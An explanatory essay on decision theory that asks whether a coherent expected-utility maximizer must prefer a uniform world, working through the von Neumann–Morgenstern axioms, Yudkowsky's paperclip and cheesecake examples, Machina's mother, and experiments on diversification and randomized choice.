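# Must a coherent expected-utility maximizer prefer a uniform world?

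## What is the claim that a pure maximizer would make everything the same?

Expected-utility theory is the standard formal account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. An agent that follows it gives every possible result a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Philosophers and economists use the theory to model rational choice, and some writers on artificial intelligence use it to predict what very capable machines would do. A common prediction is that such a machine, if it had the power, would find the one thing it values most and fill the world with copies of it, as in the stock example of a universe tiled with paperclips.

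This claim may follow from expected-utility theory alone, or it may also require assumptions about how the value of a whole depends on its parts. If so, a maximizer with different values could prefer a varied world.

### Paperclips and cheesecakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, set out the claim that a pure maximizer would make everything the same in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). The essay is mostly about people, who dislike doing the same thing over and over. Nobody wants to be bored with something as basic as breathing or as general as thinking, but between those levels people want a steady supply of new things to learn. Yudkowsky argues that evolution may have given them this desire because it made them explore, but that they now want novelty for its own sake.

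A mind could do without it. Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. It spends some resources searching for better ways to harvest stars and make clips, and the rest on harvesting and making clips with the best method found so far. Early on, it devotes a lot of resources to the search. As the search yields less and less, it searches less and produces more, using the same method until the end.

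Yudkowsky attributes the repetition in this story to the agent's utility function, which has "a single term compactly defined" (a count of paperclips), rather than to expected-utility maximization itself. Under a plain count, each additional clip adds the same utility however many already exist, and the way the clips are arranged adds nothing. He similarly says that aliens would play the best level of the best video game forever if they had no inherent preference for novelty.

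*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the conditions even more plainly. It describes a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and wants tasty cheesecake but cannot calculate the best recipe in advance. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible cheesecake once. When the expected gain from further trials is negligible, it turns all the other galaxies into the tastiest kind it has found. Yudkowsky and Soares call this optimal if the agent's preferences follow the number of cheesecakes weighted by tastiness, if the tastiness of a recipe stays stable once learned, and if the preferences contain no penalty for boredom. Without the last condition, the argument for repeating one kind of cheesecake no longer holds.

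In another passage of the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with 200 odd wants, including a taste for symmetry, that it can add up into one score. They suggest in a footnote that training an AI to use scarce resources efficiently tends to produce this sort of consistency. Adding up wants is easily confused with adding up places, but the two operations are different. Symmetry is a relation between places, so you can't calculate a world's symmetry score by grading each place separately and summing the grades. An agent can therefore have a single score for whole worlds and still care about how the parts of a world fit together.

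Yudkowsky makes a broader claim in *Value is Fragile*, also from January 2009, that "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would explore only as far as efficiency requires and then exploit the best alternative found, over and over. This claim about which utility functions are common requires some way of counting or weighting the possible functions, and the essay gives none. Even if this is true, a minority of maximizers would do something else, and they would be just as much maximizers as the rest. Yudkowsky also imagines a mind with nearly all of human value but no boredom, which replays one highly optimized experience forever. This mind differs from a better one in lacking a value, not in how well it maximizes.

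### From coherence to uniformity

A stronger inference drops the condition about simple goals. It starts from the premise that any capable agent will be coherent, meaning that its preferences fit together well enough for it to act as if it were maximizing expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales gives the usual argument for this premise, which he traces to Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky. On this argument, an agent that does not maximize expected utility will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss. A forum post, *Why you must maximize expected utility*, concludes that anyone with a consistent direction in which to steer the future must be an expected-utility maximizer.

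One can then reason as follows.

1. A capable agent is coherent.
2. A coherent agent maximizes expected utility.
3. A maximizer brings about the best thing it can.
4. So a capable agent with enough power fills the world with copies of the best thing.

Neither of Yudkowsky's essays contains this argument in full, but a reader who forgets the single compact term in the paperclip story is left with it. The problem is that the word "thing" changes meaning between lines 3 and 4. Line 3 follows from line 2 only if the best thing is the best *world* the agent can reach, while line 4 follows from line 3 only if it is the best *item*, something small enough to copy. Nothing in the four lines connects the best world to the best item, and the question is whether coherence can connect them.

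### Outcomes, lotteries and regions

Answering this question requires terms that distinguish worlds from the items in them. An *outcome* is a complete description of everything the agent cares about. It may be a whole world or a whole history of a world. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* roughly defines *preferring* one option to another as considering it more desirable or choice-worthy.

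A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the number measures how strongly the agent prefers that outcome to the alternatives, and the expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability that the act leads to each outcome. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justifies treating an agent this way by deriving the utility function from four conditions on preferences between lotteries.

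These terms all apply to whole outcomes. To state the claim about uniform worlds, we need two more. A *region* is a part of an outcome (a place, a period, or a life) that can hold one thing or another. In a *uniform outcome*, every region holds the same thing.

Whether two things count as the same depends on how finely one describes them. Yudkowsky remarks in *In Praise of Boredom* that a slightly different pixel colour does not make a video-game level new to a human player, but it might be enough novelty for aliens with a more specific idea of sameness. Uniformity also depends on scale. A world of identical cities, each with a thousand different streets, is uniform from city to city but varied within each one.

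### A world of two regions

The smallest world that can be either uniform or mixed has two regions, each of which can hold one pattern, A or B. The four possible outcomes are AA, AB, BA and BB. Suppose one agent values A at 0.5 and B at 0.4 in either region, and adds the two regions' values. Another agent also prefers AA to BB by the same margin, but prefers both mixed worlds to either uniform one.

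| Outcome | Utility for the additive agent | Utility for the variety-valuing agent |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 1 |
| AB | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| BA | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| BB | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both agents choose the option with the highest expected utility. When free to pick any outcome, the additive agent makes AA, while the variety-valuing agent makes AB or BA and is indifferent between them.

Their choices between lotteries differ in the same way. Suppose each agent can have either AA for certain or a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of AB and a 40 per cent chance of BB. For the additive agent, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86, which is less than the utility of AA, 1, so it chooses AA. For the variety-valuing agent, the gamble's expected utility is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.22, so it takes the gamble.

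No choice of values for A and B makes the right-hand column a sum of one value per region, even if each pattern can have different values in the two regions. In any such sum, AA and BB together contain each pattern once in each region, and so do AB and BA, so the two pairs must have the same total. But for the variety-valuing agent, AA and BB total 1.8, while AB and BA total 3. Its utility function therefore does not split into one term per region, and which pattern is best in one region depends on the pattern in the other.

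### Three meanings of "state"

Much of the confusion about uniform worlds comes from the different meanings of the word "state". Decision theorists speak of *states of nature*, the mutually exclusive ways the world might turn out. A coin toss has two, heads and tails, and only one of them occurs. In physics and computing, the state of a system is its *condition at one moment*, such as the position on a chessboard after twenty moves. People also use "state" loosely for *a part of the world*, which is better called a "region", as when they talk of putting every corner of the universe into the best state.

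The first distinction is between states of nature and regions. Suppose a coin toss decides between AA and BB. Patterns A and B each have probability one half, but no world that can result contains both. In the outcome AB, they exist side by side. Expected utility requires the agent to average over the two results of the toss, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 for both agents. The additive agent also values AB at 0.9, so it is indifferent between AB and the coin toss. The variety-valuing agent prefers AB, which it values at 1.5. Someone who considers only the additive agent can easily mistake the average over states of nature, which the theory requires, for a sum over regions, which is a separate assumption.

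Confusing a condition with a whole history leads to a similar mistake. If the outcome of a chess game is only its final position, two routes to the same checkmate must have the same utility. But a player might prefer some games to others, as the blog post *Aggregating utility across time* points out. We can allow for this by treating the entire sequence of stages as the outcome, without assuming that its utility divides into a utility for each stage. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* proposed much the same thing in the comments, suggesting that it may be a mistake to assign a utility to eating strawberries when one could assign it to the "whole timeless state" of having had strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday and bananas on Thursday. "State" here means a history, and the days are its regions.

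### Variety as a means and variety for its own sake

An agent can produce a varied world without caring about variety, as the cheesecake eater does for a million years. To test whether a maximizer can prefer variety, we have to set aside cases where variety is only a means to something else.

Exploration is the most familiar of these. An agent might face a row of levers, each of which always gives the same amount. It knows one that gives 10, and it has one untried lever left, which it thinks has a 10 per cent chance of giving 12 and a 90 per cent chance of giving 5. Trying that lever yields 5.7 on average, which is 4.3 less than the familiar lever. If the trial succeeds, the agent gains 2 on every later pull, so the expected gain before the trial is 0.2 per later pull. The trial is therefore worthwhile on average only if at least 22 pulls remain after it. One pull shows what the lever always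 gives, so the agent has nothing left to explore after the trial.

Some people hope that capable AIs will value novelty because they will need to explore. The essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that this doesn't follow, because an AI may have to act curious to get anything done and still not care about curiosity as an end. The objection is sound, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that did care about novelty as an end would be incoherent.

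Variety can also be a hedge against uncertainty about what is valuable. Suppose an agent is 60 per cent sure that only A has any value and 40 per cent sure that only B has. If its utility is the number of valuable regions, it prefers filling both regions with A (AA) to filling one with each (AB), because AA has an expected utility of 1.2 and AB has 1. Now suppose a second valuable region adds less than the first, with utility equal to the square root of their number. The expected utility of AA falls to 0.6 × 1.41, or about 0.85, while AB still yields 1 for certain, so the agent prefers the mixture. But if it learns that A is the valuable pattern, AA is worth 1.41 against 1 for AB, and it prefers uniformity again.

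So one rough test is to give the agent all the knowledge and power it could use and see whether it still wants the mixture. Arbital's *Complexity of value* applies a similar test to freedom and happiness. A weak agent that cares only about happiness may give people a little more freedom because it makes them happier, but a powerful one would find a more direct way to make them happy and drop the freedom. The article also quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, which includes "adventure and novelty".

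In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill concludes that exploration and hedging only partly explain the preference for a diverse future. He proposes a theory of value on which near-duplicates of an experience add less and less. He suggests that most people would not choose to relive one perfect experience endlessly, even if they would never feel bored. A critical reply, *The Reified Referent*, grants that variety may be useful, for exploration among other things, but warns that valuing it could widen the range of experience towards suffering.

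Their dispute is about whether variety deserves to be valued. The inference from coherence to uniformity can be refuted much more simply. It fails if there could be even one coherent agent, however odd its taste, that prefers AB to AA when it has no uncertainty to hedge against and nothing left to learn.

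## What do the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require, and what variety do they rule out?

Whether a coherent agent can prefer AB to AA depends on what the four conditions, or axioms, behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem require. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that people judge risky ventures by their expected utility. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern grounded this idea in axioms in 1944. Their list did not state the independence axiom separately. Other economists spelled it out between 1948 and 1952, and it has been the most disputed of the four ever since.

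### The four axioms

The axioms presuppose that an agent judges a lottery only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. If two actions lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent is indifferent between them, even if one depends on a coin flip and the other on the weather. *Why you must maximize expected utility* points out that this is a strong assumption, although writers usually build it into their definitions instead of listing it as an axiom.

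Let L, M and N be any three lotteries. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with a single entry.

- *Completeness*: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- *Continuity*: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then L mixed with a small enough chance of N is still better than M, and N mixed with a small enough chance of L is still worse than M.
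- *Independence*: L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L and N is at least as good as a mixture of M and N in the same proportion.

Continuity excludes outcomes so terrible that an agent would give up anything to avoid the tiniest chance of them. Suppose someone prefers $50 to $40, and $40 to dying today. Continuity implies that this person would accept some very small risk of death to get $50 instead of $40. People take similar risks when they drive an extra mile to save $10. *Why you must maximize expected utility* nonetheless expresses doubt that coherence requires continuity, and adopts the axiom mainly because it makes little practical difference.

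The same post has a good example of independence. A stranger offers a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. Whichever way the player bets, there is a 3 per cent chance that the stranger will cancel the game and send a science-fiction book instead. A player who would bet on heads if the game were sure to go ahead has no reason to switch to tails because of the possible cancellation, since the chance of getting the book is the same for both bets. More generally, under independence, whatever two lotteries share with the same probability makes no difference to which is better.

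### From preferences to numbers

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof that the axioms guarantee such a function is short when there are finitely many outcomes.

1. By completeness and transitivity, the set has a best outcome and a worst one. Give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. (If the agent is indifferent between them, every outcome gets the same number and there is nothing left to prove.)
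2. Consider lotteries that can only yield the best or the worst outcome. By independence, the agent prefers whichever gives the best outcome the higher probability.
3. Take any outcome *x*. Compare it with a lottery between best and worst, and gradually raise the probability of the best from 0 to 1. The lottery begins no better than *x* and ends no worse. By continuity it cannot jump from worse than *x* to better than *x*, so at some probability the agent is indifferent. That probability is the utility of *x*.
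4. Take any lottery, and replace each outcome in it with the best–worst lottery that the agent likes equally well. By independence, these replacements leave the agent indifferent. Only the best and the worst outcome now remain, and the total probability of the best is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its utility. That sum is the expected utility of the lottery.
5. By step 2, the agent prefers the lottery for which this sum is higher.

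The variety-valuing agent in the two-region world ranked AB among the best outcomes, at 1.5, and BB as the worst, at 0.8. The procedure above gives AB a utility of 1, BB a utility of 0, and AA a utility of 2/7, because the agent is indifferent between AA for certain and a gamble with a 2/7 chance of AB and a 5/7 chance of BB. A utility in this sense summarizes which gambles an agent would take, and need not measure pleasure or the quantity of anything in the world.

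The two sets of numbers describe the same agent. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves every preference between lotteries unchanged, and the theorem fixes the utility function up to changes of this kind. So a utility's being negative or zero means nothing by itself. Ratios between differences in utility are meaningful because these changes preserve them. On both scales, the step from AA up to AB is 2.5 times the step from BB up to AA.

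Other changes can keep the ranking of outcomes but alter the agent's preferences over gambles. Squaring the original utilities gives 1 for AA, 2.25 for AB and 0.64 for BB, which preserves their order. But the gamble with a 2/7 chance of AB and a 5/7 chance of BB now has an expected utility of 1.1, so an agent with the squared function would strictly prefer it to AA.

### Any assignment of numbers is coherent

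The converse of the theorem also holds. Whatever numbers an agent assigns to a finite set of outcomes, its preferences satisfy all four axioms if it ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

Completeness and transitivity hold because the averages are ordinary numbers, and any two numbers stand in order. Continuity holds because a small enough change in the probabilities changes the average as little as one likes. For independence, let *p* be the share of L or M in a mixture with N. The expected utility of the first mixture minus that of the second is

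*p* × EU(L) + (1 − *p*) × EU(N) − *p* × EU(M) − (1 − *p*) × EU(N) = *p* × (EU(L) − EU(M)).

The terms for N cancel. As long as *p* is greater than zero, the mixtures stand in the same order as L and M.

None of these checks depends on what an outcome contains. AA, AB, BA and BB are four labels with four numbers, and it makes no difference that two of the labels describe uniform worlds. The variety-valuing agent therefore satisfies the axioms as fully as the additive agent does, so coherence does not imply a preference for uniformity.

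As the number of regions grows, uniform worlds become a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Ten regions and two patterns allow 1,024 worlds, of which two are uniform, and a coherent agent could rank any of the 1,024 highest. This count doesn't show what real agents are likely to want, because their values aren't chosen by picking worlds at random. A simple goal, such as maximizing the number of paperclips, may well be more likely than a preference for one particular arrangement. But someone who expects agents to rank uniform worlds highest needs a reason from outside the axioms.

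### Probabilities and amounts

The axioms make expected utility *linear in probabilities*. If an agent will get either a prize or nothing, raising the chance of the prize from 10 to 20 per cent adds exactly as much expected utility as raising it from 80 to 90 per cent. The axioms don't require utility to be linear in *amounts*, so the tenth copy of a good thing need not add as much as the first. Some of the appeal of the inference may come from confusing these two kinds of linearity.

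Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the number of cakes it has, so one cake has a utility of 1 and four cakes have a utility of 2. A 50 per cent chance of four cakes and a 50 per cent chance of none has an expected utility of 1. The agent is therefore indifferent between this gamble and one cake for certain, even though the gamble yields two cakes on average. The gamble's expected utility is proportional to the probability of winning, but to the square root of the number of cakes won.

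The same goes for the share of a world that contains some pattern, which is easy to confuse with a probability because both run from 0 to 1. Let *s* be the share of regions filled with A, with B in all the others, and let the agent's utility be 4*s*(1 − *s*). A world of only A or only B has a utility of 0, so a coin toss between the two has an expected utility of 0. A world that is half A and half B has a utility of 1. The agent therefore prefers A in half of the regions to a half chance of A everywhere, and it is still an orthodox expected-utility maximizer.

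### Prizes that exclude each other

In the early 1950s, economists argued over a version of this problem, namely why the value of a lottery should be a sum over its prizes. In ordinary consumer theory, the value of a shopping basket is generally not the sum of what each item would be worth alone, because goods affect each other's value. A left shoe, for example, is worth very little without the right one.

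In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), the economist Paul Samuelson defended the sum on the grounds that the prizes in a lottery exclude one another. Shoes in a basket can complement each other because the buyer gets both. When a coin lands heads, the buyer of a lottery gets only the prize for heads, so the prize for tails cannot make it better or worse.

HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates this with two travel agencies that give away prizes at random, one offering a chance of a ticket to Paris and the other a chance of a ticket to London. A traveller who prefers Paris chooses the first. Suppose both agencies might now give a customer London theatre vouchers instead of a plane ticket. The vouchers go well with a trip to London, but no customer can win both, so the traveller has no reason to change agencies. If the vouchers came *in addition* to the ticket,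 the traveller might reasonably switch, and independence would allow this because "London with theatre vouchers" is a different outcome from "London". Independence therefore forbids complementarity between lotteries but allows the agent to treat things that exist together as complements.

For someone who values a pair of shoes at 1 and a single shoe at 0, a coin toss between a left shoe and a right shoe is worth 0, because either outcome leaves them with a single shoe.

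As with the shoes, an agent may value having A and B together, and the outcome AB contains both patterns. Suppose one coin toss decides between AA and BB, and another decides between AB and BA. Each region has a 50 per cent chance of getting A under either toss, but the variety-valuing agent gives the toss between the uniform worlds an expected utility of 0.9 and the toss between the mixed worlds 1.5. It would have to be indifferent between the tosses only if its preferences also satisfied additive independence, which is not one of the four axioms.

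### What a coherent agent cannot want

The axioms rule out a taste for variety that would make an agent strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. For both agents, AA has a utility of 1 and BB has a utility of 0.8, so a fair coin toss between them has an expected utility of 0.9. A biased coin would give a different figure between 0.8 and 1. A coherent agent can be indifferent between tossing a coin and simply choosing if it likes both results equally.

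Independence implies, without any use of numbers, that a coin toss between A and B cannot be better than both. Suppose A is at least as good as B. If each is mixed half and half with A, then by independence the mixture of A with A is at least as good as the mixture of B with A. The first mixture is just A and the second is the coin toss, so A is at least as good as the toss. Dropping independence does not by itself make it coherent to strictly prefer the toss. Some decision theories replace independence with a weaker axiom, *betweenness*, which says that a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) observe in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* that a strict preference for randomizing violates this axiom too.

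Under the axioms, an agent can value variety only within an outcome. It may want a world that contains two patterns, but it can't rank a gamble between two uniform worlds above both of them merely because the gamble keeps both possibilities open.

### Diamond's objection and Machina's mother

Many people think that a coin toss is sometimes better than either of its results, because it is fair. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967 against John Harsanyi, who had applied the expected-utility axioms to choices on behalf of a whole society. Suppose a policy can benefit one of two people, and society is indifferent about which. One option is to give the benefit to the first person for certain, and another is to toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. The axioms imply that these options are equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives the second person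 a fair chance.

The economist Mark Machina gave the objection its best-known form in 1989. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it outright to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother said she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she cares only about who gets the treat and with what probability, his argument seems sound, and he could repeat it after every toss he lost. Any sensible mother would tell him he had his chance. Machina thought this answer was rational, and that a theory of choice should let the risks someone has already run affect what they prefer later.

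*Why you must maximize expected utility* defends the axioms using a similar case, in which a parent has one old car to give to one of two children. If the parent cares how the decision is made, then "I tossed a coin and my younger child got the car" and "I decided that my younger child would get the car" are different outcomes, and they may have different utilities.

To apply the reply to Machina's mother, suppose the treat has a utility of 1 if she decides which child gets it, 1.2 if either child wins it in a single fair toss, and 0.9 if she tosses and then gives in to the loser's demand for another toss. At the start, tossing is worth 1.2 and deciding is worth 1, so she tosses. Once Abigail has won the toss, giving her the treat is worth 1.2 and tossing again is worth 0.9, so the mother stops. She maximizes expected utility throughout. The toss is no longer better than both of its results,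 because each result now includes the fact that she reached it fairly.

The forum post supports this treatment with another case. Suppose the parent could ask the children's old kindergarten teacher, who is a little crazy, which child behaved better, and the parent thinks each answer equally likely. The probabilities are the same as for a coin toss, so a parent who would still rather toss the coin doesn't care only about probabilities, and violates the theory before the independence axiom is applied. The mother's defenders can hardly claim that only the fifty-fifty chance matters, since the teacher offers that too. The impartiality of the method seems to matter, and it can be part of an outcome because it is a fact about what happened.

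Someone who follows Diamond might answer that fairness lies in the chances themselves, and that rewriting the outcomes hides the disagreement. Rewriting also raises the general problem of how finely to describe outcomes, because if we may always add whatever detail would make a choice coherent, the axioms begin to lose their power to constrain behaviour. But this problem can't help the argument for uniform worlds. If the mother is coherent, then coherent agents can value even more kinds of thing than the two-region example suggested. If she isn't, her mistake is wanting a gamble for its own sake, and the agent that prefers AB doesn't want a gamble.

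She would also avoid the problem if the treat were a cake, because she could cut it in half instead of flipping a coin. She could strictly prefer this to giving the whole cake to either child without violating any of the axioms.

### Do people diversify by mistake?

Machina's example of the mother is hypothetical, but experimenters have found many people who spread their choices across uncertain options. In some of these experiments, doing so clearly leaves them worse off.

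Rubinstein (2002), in *Irrational diversification in multiple decision problems*, asked economics students in Tel Aviv to imagine a deck of 100 cards, with 36 green, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 brown. Five cards drawn at random went into five envelopes, and the students had to guess the colour of each card, with an imaginary prize for every correct guess. Guessing green five times gives 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 correct guesses on average. Only 42 per cent of one class of 50 and 38 per cent of another of 74 did so. About 30 per cent of the students instead matched the proportions in the deck, guessing two greens and one of each other colour, which gives an average of 1.36.

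In this game the best answer sheet is uniform, because the prizes add up and no guess affects the value of another. Rubinstein contrasts this with experiments in which people choose products for several days ahead and pick a variety. Those people may just like variety, whereas the guessing game has a unique rational answer for anyone who wants more prizes.

The problem's framing made a large difference. Rubinstein gave another class of 50 the same four percentages, but asked them to place a security camera at one of four gates on each of five days to photograph as many messengers as possible. Seventy per cent chose the most likely gate every day. In another version, 48 students had to buy shirts for five men whose tastes they did not know, and had to estimate for themselves how popular each of two colours was. Only 8 per cent bought five shirts of the same colour.

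Rubinstein concludes that the diversifiers make a systematic mistake, and reports that students usually recognize it once he explains it. Most of the problems carried no monetary reward, so the exact percentages don't reliably predict behaviour when something is at stake, though he doubts that a few dollars would have changed much. A preference that people withdraw on reflection is weak evidence that the axioms misdescribe rational choice.

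### Do people prefer to randomize?

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015; journal version 2017) reports an experiment on choices with no clearly best answer, unlike those Rubinstein's students faced. In it, 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles chose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the first lottery offered an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens, and the second, safer one paid between 32 and 56 tokens, with 20 tokens to the dollar. In one part of the experiment, the repetitions of each question were far apart and the students did not know about them. In another, the same question came three times in a row, and the students were told so in the instructions.

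The experimenters paid each student for one randomly chosen round from these two parts, so a student could not build up a portfolio of lotteries. A student who picks the risky lottery in two rounds and the safe one in a third has a two-thirds chance of playing the risky lottery and a one-third chance of playing the safe one, if one of those rounds is chosen. For an expected-utility maximizer, that mixture is never better than choosing the better lottery all three times.

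Yet 90 per cent of the students varied their answers to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 per cent did so when they came in a row. They varied their answers almost only on hard questions, where neither lottery was obviously better. When one lottery was at least as good as the other on every count, nobody varied their answers to consecutive repetitions.

Students who varied their answers may have been indifferent between the lotteries, which the axioms permit. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore also let the students pay one token, worth five cents, to have the computer toss a coin for them, and 29 per cent did so at least once. An indifferent student would have saved the token by picking either lottery, so these choices violate expected utility if the students cared only about money.

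When asked afterwards why they had switched between consecutive repetitions, most of the switchers said they had done it on purpose, and many mentioned hedging or diversification. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". But only one round was to be paid, so varying the options didn't increase those chances. At least some of the students seem to have applied a sensible rule about portfolios where it doesn't work, much as Rubinstein's students did. In a follow-up at the California Institute of Technology with higher stakes (winnings of up to $45), 13 of 26 students still varied their answers to a question asked three times in a row.

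Other explanations treat the mixing as a real preference. In a simplified version of one, a person has two ways of scoring a lottery and can't decide which to use. Lottery L scores 10 on the first and 4 on the second, while M scores 4 and 10. A cautious person who judges each option by its lowest score gives both lotteries a 4. A coin toss between them averages 7 on both scales, so the cautious person prefers the toss. A coherent agent would have to settle on weights for the two scales. With equal weights, L, M and the toss all score 7, so the agent gains nothing by tossing.

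*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) describes deliberate randomization in general as a form of complementarity between the options in a set. Samuelson thought mutually exclusive prizes could not be complementary. Agranov and Ortoleva add in their 2022 survey that the violated axiom may instead be completeness, since people who cannot compare two options may toss a coin because they have no preference to act on.

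### A dispute over noise

It is not clear how much of this inconsistency is deliberate. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, reanalysed the Los Angeles data and ran three new experiments. They point out that the hard questions in the original study had very small differences in utility and the easy ones had large differences, with nothing in between, so a dummy variable for "hard" absorbed the effect of being close to indifference. When they added pairs of lotteries with intermediate differences, people became steadily less consistent as the two lotteries got closer in value. This is what we would expect if people have ordinary preferences and make errors in applying them.

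Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also made some choices closer by halving all the payoffs, and people then tossed a free coin more often. When the coin cost money, people took it only 4.5 per cent of the time. Of the 221 people, 56 paid for it at least once, about a quarter, which is not far from the 29 per cent in Los Angeles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues don't deny that some people like to randomize when offered the option, but they object to treating all inconsistency as evidence of that wish.

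Two replications support parts of each view. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, gave 109 students in Rome a new set of lotteries. When the repetitions were scattered and unannounced, students departed from their first choice in 34.3 per cent of decisions on easy pairs and 38.4 per cent on hard pairs. When they knew about the repetitions, the figures fell to 20.4 and 27.1 per cent. The drop suggests that inattention or forgetting explains part of the switching, but much of the switching remained.

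Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the Los Angeles design while tracking participants' mouse movements. When the repetitions of a question were scattered, 84 per cent of participants varied their answers, and when they were consecutive, 65 per cent did. After the first of several consecutive choices, participants moved the mouse in a much straighter path, as if they were carrying out a plan. But 24 per cent also varied their answers to scattered questions in which one lottery was clearly better, most likely by simple mistake.

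### Tossing a coin over other people

Experiments on sharing are closer to the case of Machina's mother. In one experiment in Agranov and Ortoleva's survey, people could take €7.50 for themselves alone, take €5 and have another person also get €5, or let a coin decide. About a third chose the coin. When people chose between money and a mug for themselves, only 6 per cent chose the coin. In another experiment, people could choose any mixture of two ways of dividing money with someone else, and about half preferred a mixture to either division.

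An even chance of keeping everything is not a fair procedure in the mother's sense, because the other person can never come out ahead. People may have liked it because a selfish result feels less like their own doing when it comes from a coin toss. As in the mother's case, a coherent agent can care about this, by assigning different utilities to "I kept the money" and "I kept the money because of a coin toss". When the choice was over a mug and affected nobody else, a toss added little to either outcome, and nearly everyone chose without one.

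## Which further assumptions make the best outcome uniform?

The axioms allow a coherent agent to rank any world highest. An argument that its best world must be uniform therefore needs further premises about how regions contribute to the value of the whole world, and three such premises are enough.

- *Independent regions*: the agent's ranking of the ways to fill a region does not depend on what fills the others.
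- *A shared ranking*: the agent ranks the options in the same order in every region.
- *Free filling*: whatever one region holds, every option is still available for the others.

### Replacing one region at a time

Suppose the agent has finitely many options for each region and a complete, transitive ranking of worlds. Then at least one option is at the top of the shared ranking. Call one such option A, and take any world with three regions, such as CBD. Replacing C with A gives ABD, which is a possible world by free filling. ABD is at least as good as CBD, because A is at least as good as C in the first region whatever the other two hold. For the same reasons, AAD is at least as good as ABD, and AAA is at least as good as AAD. By transitivity, AAA is at least as good as CBD. The same steps work from any starting world and for any number of regions, so no world is better than the one with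 A everywhere.

This proof doesn't use probability, so an agent that violated continuity or the independence axiom would still have a uniform best world if it met the three assumptions. Samuelson defended the independence axiom on the grounds that only one outcome of a lottery occurs. His defence doesn't support the assumption of independent regions, because regions exist side by side.

The proof also works under a slightly weaker first assumption, that some option is never worse than any other, in any region and whatever the rest of the world is like. For example, an agent might rate a world by its worst region. If one region holds something terrible, the agent doesn't care whether the other holds A or B, but if the first holds A, it prefers A in the other too. Its ranking of A and B depends on the rest of the world, but A is never the worse choice, so filling every region with A is still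 best.

### Ties, climates and shortages

The proof doesn't rule out ties. If A and C tie for best, then AA, AC, CA and CC are all equally good. With three tied options and ten regions, 59,049 worlds share first place, and only three of them are uniform. The agent is indifferent between those three and the rest of the tied worlds. But if A is even slightly better than C regardless of what the other regions hold, no world containing C is among the best.

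There may also be no best world. If the options get better without end, the agent can improve on any world, uniform or mixed.

The second assumption fails when different things are best in different regions. Suppose rice grows well in a wet region and wheat in a dry one, and a crop is worth 0.5 where it suits the climate and 0.4 where it doesn't. The world with each crop in the right place is worth 1, the two uniform worlds are worth 0.9 each, and the world with the crops swapped is worth 0.8. An agent with these values ranks a mixed world first, but it doesn't value mixture as such, since the other mixed world comes last. One could also describe its best world as uniform, since both regions grow "the crop that suits the climate".

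The third assumption fails when regions compete for resources. Suppose A is worth 0.5 and takes three units of some material, B is worth 0.4 and takes one unit, and the agent has four units for two regions. AA would take six units, so the agent makes AB or BA, worth 0.9. With two more units, it would make AA.

If the agent can divide the material freely, whether an even split is best depends on whether returns diminish. Suppose an agent has four units to divide between two regions, treats the regions alike, and adds up their values. If it values each region at the square root of the units there, an even split is best, with a total of 2.83, against 2 if one region gets everything. If it values each region at the square of the units there, an even split is worth 8 and putting everything in one region is worth 16, so it leaves the other region empty even though it treats them alike.

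### When regions affect each other

Without the first assumption, an agent can value variety for its own sake. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives an example with two dinners. Someone most prefers steak tonight and chicken tomorrow, followed by chicken then steak, steak both nights, and finally chicken both nights. This person wants steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's is steak.

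The agent that values variety in the two-region world has the same kind of preference. For this agent, the proof fails at the step from AB to AA, because replacing B with A in the second region makes the world worse.

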